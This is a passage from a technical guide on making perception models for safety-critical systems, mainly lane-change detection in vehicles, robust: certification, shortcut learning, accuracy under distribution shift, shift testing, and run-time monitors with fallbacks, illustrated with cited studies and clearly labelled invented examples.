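A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's output. The share of test inputs that the model gets right and that are also certified is a lower limit on robust accuracy. If a model gets 71% of test inputs right under attack, and 62% are both correct and certified, its true robust accuracy on the test set is between 62% and 71%.

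Yang and colleagues give the basic logic. If a model's scores can change by at most 1 when an input moves by r, and the correct class leads every other by at least 2, then no change of size r can put another class ahead. At worst, the correct score falls by 1 and another rises by 1, producing a tie. Finding how fast a large network's scores can change is difficult, and a bound that is easy to compute is often so loose that it certifies few inputs.

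Networks can be trained to be easy to certify, but this has greatly reduced their accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an early network of this kind, from 2018, had a clean accuracy of 27.1% on CIFAR-10. An attack lowered this only to 23.5%, so the network was stable, but it misclassified most images even without an attack. Another approach adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. Researchers have proved guarantees for this method that hold with high probability, but running the model many times for each decision may be too slow for a vehicle.

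Additive models are much easier to certify, and accuracy comparisons don't measure this further safety advantage of readable models. Suppose the curve for sideways speed changes by at most 1.5 log-odds over any interval of 0.2 metres per second. The attacker can then lower the detector's total by at most 1.5, so the detector will still flag any cut-in that it flagged with more than 1.5 to spare before the attack. If the model also uses the time until the car crosses the line, an attack on the speed changes that input too, so the calculation must cover both curves.

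A certificate covers only the inputs it was calculated for and the changes in Δ. It is no evidence about an attacker who is not limited to those changes.

### Do small changes represent physical attacks?

An attacker under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can change every pixel slightly, which usually requires access to the camera's data. An attacker with a sticker can change only a small part of a road sign, but can change that part completely. Yang and colleagues accept that limits of this kind "cover only a small portion of the space of possible attacks" and warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. Other researchers have tested rotations, shifts and smooth distortions of the image.

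A standard limit can also allow attacks that nobody could carry out. If the attacker may alter each of a car's speeds and positions separately at every moment, the worst input may give a leftward speed for a car whose position is moving right. A team that trains against such inputs loses accuracy on unaltered inputs in exchange for protection it doesn't need. It would do better to describe what another driver can physically do, simulate the resulting measurements, and use them in both training and testing.

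Protection against one disturbance may not extend to another. Liu gives examples in which training a model to resist one kind of noise makes it less resistant to another. So although a score on the RobustBench leaderboard is useful for comparing training methods, a safety case needs the model to be tested against the attack in its own threat model.

### Side effects

Robust training also changes what a model learns. Tsipras and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affects a network's loss and plotted the results as images. The match between these images and the features people notice was much closer for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. This makes sense, because adversarial training discourages the network from using patterns too faint for people to see. An engineer may find a post-hoc explanation of such a network easier to use, but the network is still opaque.

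In a simple scoring model, robustness and readability can improve together. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) reports that raising the noise level in training made the model more robust and reduced the number of distinct rules in it, while accuracy fell. A team that has already accepted a small loss of accuracy for readability may therefore gain some robustness as well.

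Adversarial training can reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites studies in which adversarially trained models had large differences in accuracy and robustness between classes or groups. An average accuracy loss of 5 points could include a loss of 1 point on cars and 20 on motorcycles, so the team should check again after adversarial training that each class meets its minimum requirement.

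Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can also make a model rely more on spurious features, which match the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can happen. Adversarial training puts all the weight on the strong feature because an attacker can't reverse it. Suppose that feature matches the label 95% of the time in the country where the team collected its data but only 60% of the time in another, while the weak features behave the same in both. With no attacker, the robust classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 60% in the second country, while the ordinary classifier's stays at 99.87%.

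## Testing and improving accuracy on inputs unlike the training data

A function can lose accuracy in a new country even if nobody has trained it to resist attacks, because ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not the pattern holds elsewhere. Mohseni and colleagues call the extra error in the new setting distributional error. It applies to inputs that the function must still get right. Recognising and rejecting unfamiliar inputs is a separate task, done by a monitor.

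### How a shortcut raises clean accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy

A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model exploits. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model trained on images of cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly on sand, which then labels any animal on green grass a cow. More formally, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) splits the inputs into core features, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and in use, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label differs between the two.

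Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training data. A model that identifies an animal from the grass in the background as well as the animal's shape gets a lower average loss, and the calculation doesn't account for the grass being unreliable.

Suppose a function predicts whether a car about to change lane will move left or right, and one cue is the car's sideways drift. The figures here are invented. In half of the recordings, the drift is clear and indicates the correct direction 98% of the time. In the other half, it is faint and indicates the correct direction 70% of the time. These figures are the same in every country.

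The second cue is the overtaking rule "left if the car is closing in on a slower vehicle, otherwise right". In the training country, where traffic drives on the right, the rule is correct 90% of the time, regardless of how clear the drift is. In a country where traffic drives on the left, it is correct only 10% of the time.

A model that uses only the drift is right in 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84% of cases in both countries. A model that uses both cues makes the fewest training errors if it follows the drift when it is clear and the overtaking rule when the drift is faint. Its accuracy is then:

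- training country: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 90% = 94%
- new country: 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 10% = 54%

The shortcut raises clean accuracy by 10 points but lowers shifted accuracy by 30 points. More recordings from the training country wouldn't help, because the shortcut usually works there.

Using a shortcut is harmful only if the shortcut becomes much less reliable. If the rule is correct in a share s of cases in the new country, the two-cue model's accuracy there is 49% + 50% × s, which exceeds the drift-only model's 84% whenever s is above 70%. If s is 80%, for example, the two-cue model's accuracy drops from 94% to 89% but is still higher than the drift-only model's.

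The trade-off is unavoidable for a model whose only inputs are these two cues. It disappears if the navigation system also provides the side of the road traffic drives on and the training data include both kinds of country. The model can then reverse the rule where necessary and reach 94% accuracy in each.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which an object's shape determines its label. The object's colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in the training data and disagreed 98% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training reached about 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the test data. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

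### Evidence that clean and shifted accuracy rise together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. In most of their tests, the points fell close to a rising line. If models often relied on shortcuts that reverse on shifted data, the most accurate models on ordinary test data would often have done badly on the shifted data.

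The accuracies were plotted on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so that 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. R² measures how well a straight line fits, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs to a newly collected set of the same classes | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs to the same images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
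| ImageNet photographs to a newly collected set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered objects to changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photographs to new camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs to new camera locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the same line relating accuracy on data like the training data to accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, so a model's accuracy there could be predictable but still too low for safe use.

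Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise with a simple model of the data. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. When there are many input features, every linear classifier then approximately satisfies:

probit(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(clean accuracy)

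With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, clean accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to shifted accuracies of 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%. The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of what the models learned. A reversed shortcut breaks this assumption because it changes the feature the models rely on.

The type of noise can also matter. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

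### A failure in an unseen hospital

Their most worrying exception came from Camelyon17, a collection of small images of tissue from breast-cancer patients. The model must decide whether each image contains tumour. The training images come from some hospitals and the shifted test images from another, which stains and scans its samples differently.

Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. The task has only two possible answers, so the worst of these models did no better than chance. The variation remained when they averaged each type of model over ten training runs. A team that tested these models only on images from the original hospitals would not have known which ones would stay accurate at the new one.

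### Evidence that they can move in opposite directions

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at the same tissue images. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, which differed only in the random seed used in training, for between one and ten passes through the data. Repeating each combination with ten further seeds gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy.

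The differences in clean accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other, which produced a wider range. Shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy at first and then fell, so a team that kept improving clean accuracy would eventually have made the model worse at the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues then pooled the ten networks and kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes. The falling pattern disappeared, and the points formed a vertical band because clean accuracy was similar across classifiers while shifted accuracy varied widely. The researchers also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets without using the penalty. These results show that the trade-off occurs in real data, but the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often.

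### What decides between the two patterns

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since Miller and colleagues had already reported that the line does not hold for the tissue images. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the line on a new task. Later work has identified several relevant factors.

It matters whether the test includes a shift that makes shortcuts harmful. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts. It shows that under these conditions, accuracy on the shifted data no longer rises with accuracy on data like the training set. The two still rose together in most of the leading datasets checked, which suggests that these datasets can't test whether a model avoids shortcuts. In the invented example,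 the two-cue model would score higher on a benchmark of countries where the overtaking rule is correct 80% of the time, and the benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem with left-hand traffic.

Wrong labels can also reverse the pattern. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the type of object correlated with the region. When they corrupted the labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label, networks with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The two accuracies rose together when the researchers left the labels uncorrupted and, less closely, when they stopped training before the networks had fitted all the wrong labels.

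A network can fit a wrong label only by using incidental details of that example. Each detail has little effect on other examples from the same source, but a new setting may change many of them at once. In a simple linear simulation with some wrong labels, adding training data increased accuracy on clean data but reduced it on shifted data, because the larger dataset contained more wrong labels to memorise. Corrupting half the labels is extreme, and on coloured digits, clean and shifted accuracy remained positively related when few labels were wrong. Still, a team has good reason to check its labels and to be suspicious of a model that fits every training example.

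An average over the whole shifted test set can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes about 1,800 models trained on chest X-rays from four collections and tested on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, clean and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset with the lowest correlation, and found 55,000 X-rays (77%) where it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher clean accuracy tended to be less accurate on these X-rays. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were over-represented in this subset.

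Here is an invented example of how this can happen with 1,000 test recordings:

| Model | Correct among 750 ordinary recordings | Correct among 250 night recordings | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 690 (92%) | 150 (60%) | 840 |
| B | 675 (90%) | 200 (80%) | 875 |

Model B is 3.5 points better overall but worse on three-quarters of the recordings.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for the least favourable subset, so data from the next hospital won't necessarily resemble it. But they measured the correlation on models they hadn't used in the search, and randomly chosen subsets of the same size still gave strongly positive correlations. The most frequently misclassified images gave only weak correlations, so difficult images alone don't explain the result. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of a set of drawings to more than three-quarters of the X-rays.

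Finally, the pattern depends on which models a study includes. A study with both weak and strong models tends to show a rising line, because almost any competent model beats a poor one on every kind of input. A safety team usually has to choose between models with similar clean accuracy, and a line fitted to hundreds of varied models is much less informative for that choice.

### When clean accuracy can rank the candidates

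Clean accuracy is a reasonable first guide if the expected shift leaves the meaning of the main cues unchanged, the labels are mostly right, and the candidates differ by several points. A detector with 95% clean accuracy will probably also beat one with 85% in light fog. Clean accuracy is a poor guide if the relationship between a shortcut cue and the label could reverse, or if the candidates are within a point or two of each other. It also can't show that the best-ranked candidate meets a minimum requirement in the new setting.

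Recent medical results show that it is hard to know beforehand which case applies. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranked models for images from swallowed capsule cameras. The ranking on one dataset agreed much better with the ranking on a second dataset than with the ranking on a third, and nobody could have predicted this from the first dataset alone. Even on the second dataset, a model that had ranked eighth on the first came second, so a team that tested only its top few models externally could have missed it.

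Worst-group accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which studies data pooled from several sources, worst-group accuracy before a change in the relation between source and label did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy afterwards. The later accuracy depended strongly on the size of the change.

Some methods try to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting without labelled data from that setting. *STAMP* (2026) claims to rank models using only the original data, and reports strong predictions for 71 models on nine benchmarks. Such a ranking would be very useful for choosing which candidates to test first. However, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that existing prediction methods failed on datasets with strong shortcuts and worked when the researchers grouped images in a way that avoided them. A prediction method may therefore fail when a safety team needs it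 most, so it shouldn't replace a test on labelled data from the new setting.

### Designing a shift test

A shift test can start from the list of varying conditions the team made when it set the robustness requirements. For lane changes, the list might include the side of the road, speed limits, lane layout, traffic density, weather, sensor model, sensor age and the version of the perception software. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends analyzing both the operating domain and the variation in the data, since each analysis can reveal something the other misses.

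The team should hold out whole sources of data for testing, such as countries, sensor models or seasons. A random split puts recordings from the same drive into both training and test data, so both contain the same road and the same sensor fault. With data from five countries, the team can train five times, each time leaving out a different country and testing on it. It should keep at least one further source untouched until the end, because repeatedly using a test set to choose between models makes its scores too optimistic.

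A large number of recordings can give false confidence here, because a million recordings from two countries still provide only two examples of what a country can be like.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a fake-news detector that had an F1 score of 0.99 on a random split but 0.81 when the test articles covered topics missing from training. Part of the loss came from the alarm threshold, which didn't suit the new mix of articles. Average precision, which doesn't depend on one threshold, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Reporting both measures separates the loss due to the threshold from the rest, but choosing a better threshold requires labelled data from the new setting.

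A simple way to check whether two datasets differ is to mix equal numbers of recordings from both, train a classifier to tell which dataset each recording came from, and test it on drives it hasn't seen. If the datasets are alike, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 independent test recordings, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 60% is strong evidence of a difference. The features the classifier uses also help show how the datasets differ.

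A difference between the datasets may be harmless, such as a change in how the recorder rounds speeds. A score near 50% doesn't prove that the datasets match, because the classifier may be too weak or the relation between inputs and labels may have changed. In the invented example, drivers in two countries could have identical speeds and gaps but overtake on opposite sides, and only labelled recordings would reveal that difference.

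**Report the worst group as well as the average.** *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a label and an attribute that may act as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group with the lowest score. Grouping can reveal a shortcut even in data from the training country. The two-cue model in the invented example is right in 99% of the cases that follow the overtaking rule but in only 49% of those that break it:

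- training country: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 49% = 94%
- new country: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 49% = 54%

A team that had thought to group recordings in this way could have predicted the failure without leaving home.

Averages can also hide differences between training methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports accuracy on PACS, a set of objects in four visual styles, with each style in turn left out of training:

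| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| IRM | 81.1% | 71.1% |
| SAGM | 86.4% | 80.7% |
| GMoE | 87.3% | 76.7% |

GMoE has the best average of these four, but SAGM is 4 points better on the worst style. Results for SAGM varied by up to 3.2 points on one style, so the ranking isn't certain.

The worst group's score also tends to be too low when the groups are small. If ten groups of 100 recordings all have a true accuracy of 95%, the lowest measured score will typically be 91% or 92% by chance. It is also a mistake to trust a small group just because it has no errors. If the function misses none of 300 independent cut-ins on snow, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. The team should give a confidence interval for each group and collect more data for the groups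 that matter most.

Some weak groups don't correspond to any attribute on the list. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* describes a method that groups X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. Errors were concentrated in certain groups, although the method formed them without using information about errors. A similar method might reveal sensor faults that nobody thought to list.

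A team with unlabelled data from the new setting can estimate the error there before labels arrive by reweighting its existing test results to match the new conditions. Suppose a detector errs on 2% of dry recordings and 8% of wet ones. If 10% of recordings are wet, the overall error is 2.6%. In a country where 50% are wet, it would be 5%. This calculation assumes that the detector is equally accurate on wet roads in both countries, so it won't reveal a shortcut whose link to the correct answer reverses in the new country.

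*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends this idea to cases where past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. A hospital, for example, may know the result of a test only for patients whose doctors ordered it. On intensive-care records, the paper's estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only the shift in inputs or only the missing outcomes. Such an estimate can help a team decide where to collect labels first, but it relies on assumptions too strong for it to replace a shift test.

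### Collecting broader data

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the shortcut fails. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) illustrates this with digits whose colours predict their labels, except in one setting where the relation reverses. After adding training data in which colour predicted the label less strongly but in the same direction, accuracy in the reversed setting was still far below accuracy in the other settings. Adding data in which the relation reversed brought the accuracies much closer together.

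A few recordings from the left-hand-traffic country may not be enough. In the invented example, the two-cue model stops using the overtaking rule for faint drifts only when the rule is right in less than 70% of the training data. If a share u of the data comes from that country, the rule is right in 0.9 − 0.8u of the data, so u has to exceed 25%. The team can collect that many recordings or give greater weight to the ones it has. Either way, giving up the shortcut lowers the model's clean accuracy in the original country from 94% to 84%, unless the model can tell the two countries apart.

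Teams often save money by labelling only the recordings the current model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why this fails once the model has learned a shortcut. The model is then confidently wrong about the examples that would correct it, so the method doesn't select them. Choosing recordings by country, weather or sensor is safer than choosing them by the model's uncertainty alone.

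### Augmenting the data

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as images with different colours or added blur. On the tissue images, Miller and colleagues found that strong augmentation greatly reduced the variation in accuracy at the new hospital but didn't eliminate it. The augmentation probably helped because some alterations resembled differences in staining and scanning.

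For lane changes, the team can swap left and right in each recording, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. If the team adds a mirrored copy of every recording, the overtaking rule is correct only half the time and the model stops using it. Clean accuracy again falls by 10 points, but the team doesn't have to pay to collect training data abroad. Mirroring doesn't reproduce other differences between the countries, such as speed limits, so the team would still need some real recordings for testing.

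### Starting from a large pretrained model

A model pretrained on broad data may already have learned to ignore changes that the team's own dataset doesn't include. Miller and colleagues took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them, meaning they continued the training on the new task. The pretrained networks had higher clean and shifted accuracy. On satellite images, they stayed on the same line as other models, so their shifted accuracy rose only as much as their clean accuracy would predict. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line, possibly because ImageNet includes more camera angles. On the tissue images, pretraining didn't make shifted accuracy more predictable.

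Model size seems to matter less for robustness once clean accuracy is taken into account. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger models lost less accuracy as researchers gradually made images harder, but their higher clean accuracy explained the advantage. Within one model family, the larger models did slightly worse after the researchers adjusted for clean accuracy.

Published results for large pretrained models may also be too favourable. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that standard shift benchmarks are too easy for such models, perhaps because the pretraining data already contained similar images. A team can reduce this risk by testing on its own unpublished recordings. Pretraining usually does not reduce clean accuracy, but it may require a larger and less readable network than the hardware or the safety case allows.

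### Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove some of the robustness that a pretrained model had. Teney and colleagues cite experiments in which shifted accuracy rose faster than usual early in fine-tuning and lost this advantage later. Stopping early is one response. Another is to average the weights, the fitted numbers inside the network, from before and after fine-tuning:

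θ = (1 − a) × θ₀ + a × θ₁, with a between 0 and 1

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned model, and a sets how far the average moves from θ₀ to θ₁. Both models must have the same structure. The method makes most sense if the pretrained model can already do the task to some extent, as an image model trained on captions often can. The average is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either original.

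A team can try eleven values of *a* without further training and plot clean accuracy against accuracy on the held-out sites. If clean accuracy drops from 95% to 94.5% while the worst site improves from 80% to 86%, the change will often be worthwhile. If accuracy falls sharply in the middle of the range, the two sets of weights are too different to average. This remedy isn't available without a suitable pretrained model to start from, and there may not be one for a lane-change detector that uses tracked speeds and positions.

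### Training for the worst distribution

Other training methods are designed to learn only patterns that hold in every source, with mixed results. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that DomainBed, a standard comparison of 14 such methods, found that most of their reported gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains on medical data only when the shortcut was extremely strong. In those cases, ordinary training did worse than chance after the shortcut reversed. The special methods did better, but were still much less accurate than a model trained without the shortcut. Some recent methods do better in the PACS results above, but ordinary training is still a necessary baseline.

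Distributionally robust training tackles the problem more directly by preparing for the worst of several possible distributions:

minimise over θ: the largest, over all Q in U, of the average loss L(f(x), y) on examples (x, y) from Q

U is the set of distributions the team wants to cover. If U contains every mixture of the known groups, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training then minimises the loss on the worst group, however rare it is.

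The National Academies warn that a model trained in this way may be "extremely conservative" and perform poorly as a result. Here are two invented detectors on roads where heavy spray makes up 1% of driving:

| Detector | Error in clear conditions | Error in heavy spray | Average error with 1% spray | Average error with 10% spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% | 12% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
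| Worst-group training | 9% | 11% | 9.0% | 9.2% |

Worst-group training lowers the error in spray by 1 percentage point but more than quadruples the average error on these roads. If weather records show that spray never exceeds 10% of driving in the ODD, the team can restrict U to mixtures with at most 10% spray. Ordinary training then has a much lower worst-case average error, 3.0% against 9.2%. If the requirements set a separate limit for errors in spray, the team must still apply it.

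Over-caution can also come from errors that training can't remove. A group may have the highest loss because many of its labels are wrong or because the sensors recorded almost nothing useful. Worst-group training will then reduce accuracy on other groups for very little benefit. Before using this method, the team should inspect the worst group's recordings, correct wrong labels, and exclude recordings that nobody could label reliably.

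The National Academies suggest combining robust training with adaptation while the system is running, for example by mixing several models or switching between them. A vehicle could avoid most of the loss in the table by using one detector in clear conditions and another in spray, but only if it can reliably identify the current conditions.

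## Adding a monitor and a fallback

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, and a readable model may be less accurate than an opaque one. A team can avoid some of this loss by dividing the work between components instead of requiring one model to have every property. A monitor checks at run time whether the system should use the model's output. A fallback is what the system does when the monitor rejects an output, such as slowing down, handing control to a person or switching to another model.

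### Four arrangements

The simplest monitor compares the model's confidence score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the model's label goes to the planning module. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. Researchers call this selective prediction.

An OOD detector runs alongside the model and calculates how unusual the model's input or internal values are. If they are too unusual, the system discards the model's output and triggers the fallback, even if the model is confident.

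In a doer-checker pair, a complex model proposes an output, and a simple component must accept that output before it reaches the planning module. The checker doesn't solve the whole task, so it can be small enough to verify by conventional methods. A checker for lane changes might accept "lane keeping" only if the neighbouring car isn't moving quickly towards the line. If it examined only cut-in predictions, it could remove false alarms but would never find a missed cut-in.

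Diverse models can also check each other. Two or more models process the same scene, ideally with different sensors, designs and training data, and the system uses an output only if they agree. MixedNUTS instead merges the scores of its two models. The rule for combining the outputs determines which errors become rarer. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of cut-ins and raise false alarms in 1% of other cases, independently. If the vehicle brakes only when both raise an alarm, the pair misses about 2% of cut-ins and raises false alarms in 0.01% of other cases. If the vehicle brakes when either raises an alarm, the pair misses 0.01% of cut-ins and raises false alarms in about 2% of other cases.

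### Rejecting low-confidence outputs

A selective predictor has two performance measures. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system uses the model's output, and selective error is the share of those outputs that are wrong. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 300 of them wrong, and the monitor rejects 1,000, including 200 of the wrong ones. Coverage is 90%, and the error falls from 3% to 100 / 9,000, or about 1.1%. Selective error means little without coverage, because a monitor can make the error very low by rejecting nearly every output.

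The right threshold depends on the harm from each outcome. If a wrong output does E units of harm on average, the fallback does F, and the model is right with probability p, the system should reject the output when (1 − p) × E > F. If a wrong output is 50 times as harmful as the fallback, the system should reject every output with p below 98%.

This rule requires a calibrated model, which is right 98% of the time when its confidence is 98%. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues warn in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that deep networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities. The National Academies note that this correction needs very little data, and that engineers can adjust it during operation if the right answer soon becomes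 known. When a model predicts the paths of nearby cars, the right answer is known within a few seconds.

With two possible labels, temperature scaling doesn't change which outputs the model is most confident about, so it helps a team set the threshold but doesn't make confidence any better at separating errors from correct outputs. Henne and colleagues add that temperature scaling stops working on inputs very different from the training data, where the team needs it most.

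A model can also output a set of labels that contains the right one with a stated probability, such as 99%. If a lane-change detector outputs "lane keeping or left lane change", the planning module can prepare for the more dangerous of the two. The stated probability holds only if the inputs resemble the calibration data.

### How OOD detectors score an input

Most OOD detectors reduce an input to one number and compare it with a threshold. The number may be the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any label. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Using confidence this way requires no extra training, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) reports that it remains competitive with more elaborate scores.

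Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The features e(x) are the values in the network's second-last layer. From the training data, the engineer calculates the average features μ of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The score is:

distance(x) = the smallest, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training inputs hardly vary.

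Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild the training data well, so a large difference between an input and its rebuilt version suggests that the input is unfamiliar. This can fail on simple inputs, such as readings from a frozen sensor that reports the same speed at every moment, because they may be very easy to rebuild.

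Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's quality. The AUROC is the AUC described earlier, with OOD inputs as the positive examples, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is measured at a single threshold, which Li and colleagues set so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs. They then report the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. The name could equally mean the share of normal inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, so a team should check which definition a benchmark uses.

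A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly. Suppose the scores of normal and OOD inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. The detector catches about 75% of OOD inputs if it may reject 5% of normal ones, but only about 22% if it may reject one normal input in 1,000.

### What benchmarks show, and whether they ask the right question

Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, confidence-type scores also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. In a smaller test, a network could tell aircraft, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, but the feature distance separated pictures of dogs from these classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

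They argue that better scores won't fix this. A confidence score measures how uncertain the model is between its labels, and a feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither is the probability that the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell cats from trucks need not learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. Conversely, an ImageNet photograph showing several objects gets a low confidence score even though it comes from the training distribution.

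Common ways to improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs have drawbacks. In outlier exposure, engineers train the model to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar examples. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but it reduced accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes by over 10%. A team may therefore have to choose between a model that stays accurate on shifted inputs and one that detects new classes. Combining many models to estimate uncertainty does not solve the problem either, because the models' predictions become more similar as their training data grow, including on inputs unlike those data.

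Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should aim to find the inputs on which the model errs, wherever they come from, rather than OOD inputs. They simulated a perfect OOD detector on 54 combinations of network and OOD dataset by telling it which inputs were OOD. Even when the OOD inputs belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also erred on ordinary test images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were blurred, brightened or adversarial.

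A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can still reject correct outputs. In one example, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. If the detector rejected all the brightened images as OOD, about four in five of its rejections would discard a correct output.

The two criticisms lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. If a monitor rejects an ambiguous but familiar photograph, Li and colleagues count a failure, but Guérin and colleagues count a success if the model was wrong. The second method suits a safety team better, and the team can apply it to its existing labelled test data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, also uses the second method. The dog is a problem under both methods because a model with no label for dogs can't classify one correctly.

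Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting the monitor only to training examples that the model gets right, which is easy to do. Engineers normally use all the training data. Leaving out the examples that the model gets wrong raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, and barely changed the share of its rejections that were justified.

### What happens when unfamiliar inputs are rare

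Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 90% of them but falsely rejects 5% of the rest. These invented figures describe a better detector than most of those in the benchmarks above. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector rejects 585 of every 10,000 inputs (5.85%), but only 90 of those rejections (about 15%) are justified. It also misses 10 OOD inputs (0.1% of all inputs). At one decision a second, it would trigger the fallback about 210 times an hour. For half the rejections to be justified, the false-rejection rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

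The vehicle could wait for three suspicious inputs in a row before reacting. This would make false rejections very rare if they were independent, but inputs one second apart are nearly the same, so false rejections tend to come in runs. Waiting would also delay the vehicle's reaction to real problems.

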